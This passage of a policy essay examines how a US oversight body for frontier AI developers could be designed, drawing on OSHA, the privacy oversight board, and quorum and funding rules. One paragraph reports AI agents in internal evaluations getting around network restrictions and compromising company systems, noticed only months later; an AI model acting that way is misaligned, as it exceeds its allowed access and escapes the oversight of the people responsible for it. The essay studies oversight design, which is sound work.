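OSHA covers millions of workplaces, but only a small number of firms build frontier models. Ball argues that the law can therefore follow their work fairly easily without a large increase in government capacity. If there were six such developers, assigning 20 permanent inspectors to each would take 120 people, about a tenth of OSHA's enforcement staff in 2026. This advantage may not last. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators would need much more capacity if many new companies reached the frontier and released open-source systems.

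Having few firms also helps the opposition, because six companies can agree on a position much more easily than the employers of 1970 could.

Some AI companies are asking for rules, however. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Each company can slow itself but not its rivals, so it would benefit from a regulator that binds them all. OSHA offered most employers no such benefit. Still, the large employers who accepted a safety law in principle in 1967 did so only on their own terms, and AI companies' support may also shrink once there is a draft law to argue about.

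National security officials could be useful allies for an oversight body, since they want to know what the models can do and whether foreign spies can steal them. But they may want American laboratories to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Security officials will therefore probably do more to help the body get access than to help it halt anything.

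Public alarm could make it politically riskier to vote for a weak law, and a crisis could make it much riskier still. A pivotal legislator who accepts an agency at 60% strength today might accept one at 90% after an AI system causes a serious accident. Toy recalls had a similar effect on product safety law in 2008. But when Congress created a stronger mortgage regulator that year, the housing market was already collapsing. A crisis can also destroy a weak agency, since Lewis lists large, visible failures among the reasons governments close agencies.

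Before a crisis occurs, legislators could pass powers that take effect only after a defined event, such as a model operating outside its developer's control for a day. Developers and supporters of oversight can agree on such a power if they differ on how likely the event is. Suppose the power, once in effect, would be a loss of 10 for developers and a gain of 10 for supporters. If the developers' lobbyists put the chance of the event at 5% and supporters put it at 40%, the lobbyists would expect an average loss of only 0.5, while supporters would expect an average gain of 4.

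Someone would still have to notice the event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A trigger that depends on the developer's report could therefore come months late.

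### The danger of a regulator that is too strong

Some people who fear AGI might still want to limit an AGI oversight body. An official who can halt any laboratory could spare a friendly company, punish one that refused a political favor, or demand a model for the government's own use. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss that official at will. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* acknowledges that greater regulatory capacity brings a risk of abuse, but argues that oversight probably cannot keep up with the technology without that capacity.

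Ball considers a central regulator a poor choice for practical and political reasons. He proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark had earlier proposed a related market in private regulators. *Both eyes open* argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a public one, though it does not model capture formally.

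Private regulators would have the same reason to be lenient as evaluators paid by developers, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. A reckless developer could also decline to join a voluntary scheme, and the government would need its own experts to judge whether the private regulators were doing their job.

Fear of abuse justifies some divisions of power much better than others. If two officials must agree before a halt begins, one vacancy can prevent it. The law could instead let one official begin a halt but require an independent tribunal's consent to extend it beyond two weeks. A president could then misuse the power only briefly, and the body could still act in an emergency.

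A tribunal that hears only developers' appeals offers no protection when an official approves a friend's dangerous model, because the developer will not appeal. To prevent favoritism as well as persecution, the law would have to make the oversight body publish its reasons for approving a model and let somebody outside the company challenge the approval.

### When the government builds AGI itself

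A government might also build AGI itself or take over a company's project. The overseer would then have to restrain the executive branch. Fines would have little effect, because the money would only move from one public account to another. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews federal counterterrorism programs, is a useful American precedent.

*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts how Congress designed the board. Congress created it in 2004 on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. The board was part of the president's office, and the president could remove its members at will. The White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned. In 2007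 Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency. Its five members require Senate confirmation and serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

The board's members can see classified records, but Congress twice declined to give them subpoena power. If somebody outside the government refuses to cooperate, the board has to ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The Attorney General belongs to the administration under review and may refuse the request with a written explanation. The board can analyze programs and give advice, but it cannot stop a program.

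The Senate did not confirm anyone to the new board until August 2012, but the board soon did valuable work. In January 2014 it reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion the next year.

In January 2025 the White House asked the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign, then dismissed them. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats sued, and the district court ruled for them in May, inferring from the board's structure that Congress had meant to protect its members from dismissal. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), because the statute contained no explicit protection and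 the court would infer one only for officials who judge cases. It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the court to side with the board.

The board has continued to publish reports. Williams explained in a speech that, a few months before the firings, its members adopted a policy that lets the staff release reports as long as one member remains. In an April 2026 report, the staff praised Section 702, a law that let the government collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, and warned that the FBI might be making too few searches for Americans' information in the data. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs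 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes civil liberties advocates who dismissed the report as the work of one member. Section 702 has since been repealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

The staff have criticized the executive branch too. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later report that found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor. That criticism is mainly about how well the FBI works, so it is weak evidence that the board would still object to an intrusion on privacy. Williams's term ended in January 2026, and the law allows a member to stay only one extra year. Without new appointments, the board could be empty by February 2027, and the staff policy would no longer apply.

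An overseer of a state AGI project would probably get similar terms, with access to secrets and a duty to report but no power to compel changes or halt work. The department running the project would resist anything stronger, and could fairly argue that foreign rivals would learn from a public dispute. Even the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons complex, relies mainly on recommendations to the Secretary of Energy.

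Congress could avoid the removal problem by putting the overseer in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so this overseer could inspect and report but not order a halt. Congress would have to restrain the project through its control of funding, for example by paying for each stage only after the overseer had reported on the last one. Spending conditions have weakened OSHA, but here they would be among the few restraints a president could not easily remove. They would fail if Congress were as eager as the president to finish the project.

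### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to specify in the statute whose interpretation prevails. Congress could require the tribunal to accept the oversight body's published reading of its own rules unless that reading is arbitrary, as it did for aviation in 1992. Developers would lose the chance of a friendlier reading from the tribunal, but they would know in advance what the rules meant. Opponents might resist because unclear authority gives them another argument in every case. The provision would also settle fewer disputes than it once would have, since courts now decide for themselves what the statute means.

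Making orders binding during an appeal would do more than any other remedy to solve the problem of speed. Mine safety law already does this for ordinary citations. But a developer may lose months of work to a mistaken order, and developers would resist both for that reason and because they benefit from delay. A firm deadline for the ruling would limit the loss. However, if orders lapsed when the tribunal missed its deadline, every appealed order would lapse while the tribunal had no members to rule on it.

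If the tribunal cannot rule in time, either side could take the dispute directly to a federal judge. The judge would know less about AI than the tribunal and would have to handle secret evidence, but the developer would at least get an answer. Developers could accept this fairly easily because it helps them too.

AI companies would fight harder against letting employees, state governments or members of the public sue when the oversight body ignores a danger, because one agency is easier to persuade than every possible plaintiff. Such suits could also be misused by a company to slow a competitor. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a disaster has happened.

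Letting members stay until they are replaced would prevent vacancies caused by neglect, but it would also let a president keep a friendly member in office for years without a new Senate vote. The agency's opponents would object because they could no longer disable it without a vote by leaving seats empty. As at the FEC, the rule does little against a hostile president. Edward Felten, one of the privacy board members dismissed in 2025, had a right to stay until January 2026, which would have preserved the quorum for another year. A separate tribunal may be no safer. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the Supreme Court, a day after *Slaughter*, left in place the firing of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which judges federal employees' job disputes.

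The law could also set rules for when the body lacks a quorum. In July 2026 the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, lost its leaders. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* that career staff could continue daily work but that the vacancies might affect decisions on voting technology and standards. If an AGI body could not update its tests because it lacked a quorum, they would soon be outdated.

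The rule for what happens when the body lacks a quorum affects who wants its seats filled. If developers may proceed, their allies gain from vacancies. If developers must stop, a president could halt the industry by firing a few members. A compromise would keep existing orders in force but allow no new ones, which gives both sides some reason to fill the seats. However, the body could not then correct a mistaken order or respond to a new danger unless a remaining official could issue short-term emergency orders. Opponents would object that one person should not hold that power, and the privacy board's recent reports give them some support.

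Independent funding, such as a levy on developers that the body can spend without yearly approval, would deny opponents a yearly chance to cut the budget and remove the pressure that Fannie Mae's lobbyists put on its regulator. It would also weaken Congress's control over an agency that might abuse its powers. With only six developers paying equal shares of the levy, the body would lose a sixth of its income if one closed or moved abroad.

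*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats dedicated funding, required expertise, statutory independence and broad legal authority as signs of a strong oversight body. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would probably have scored well on most of these, since it gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. Independent funding can protect an agency from Congress, but not from a director who does not want to spend the money. A 2025 court decision cleared the way for the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, to fire up to 90% of the staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court* (2026). The full appeals court reconsidered the case, and Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reports that it later declined to immediately approve a plan to lay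 off about half of the remaining workforce.
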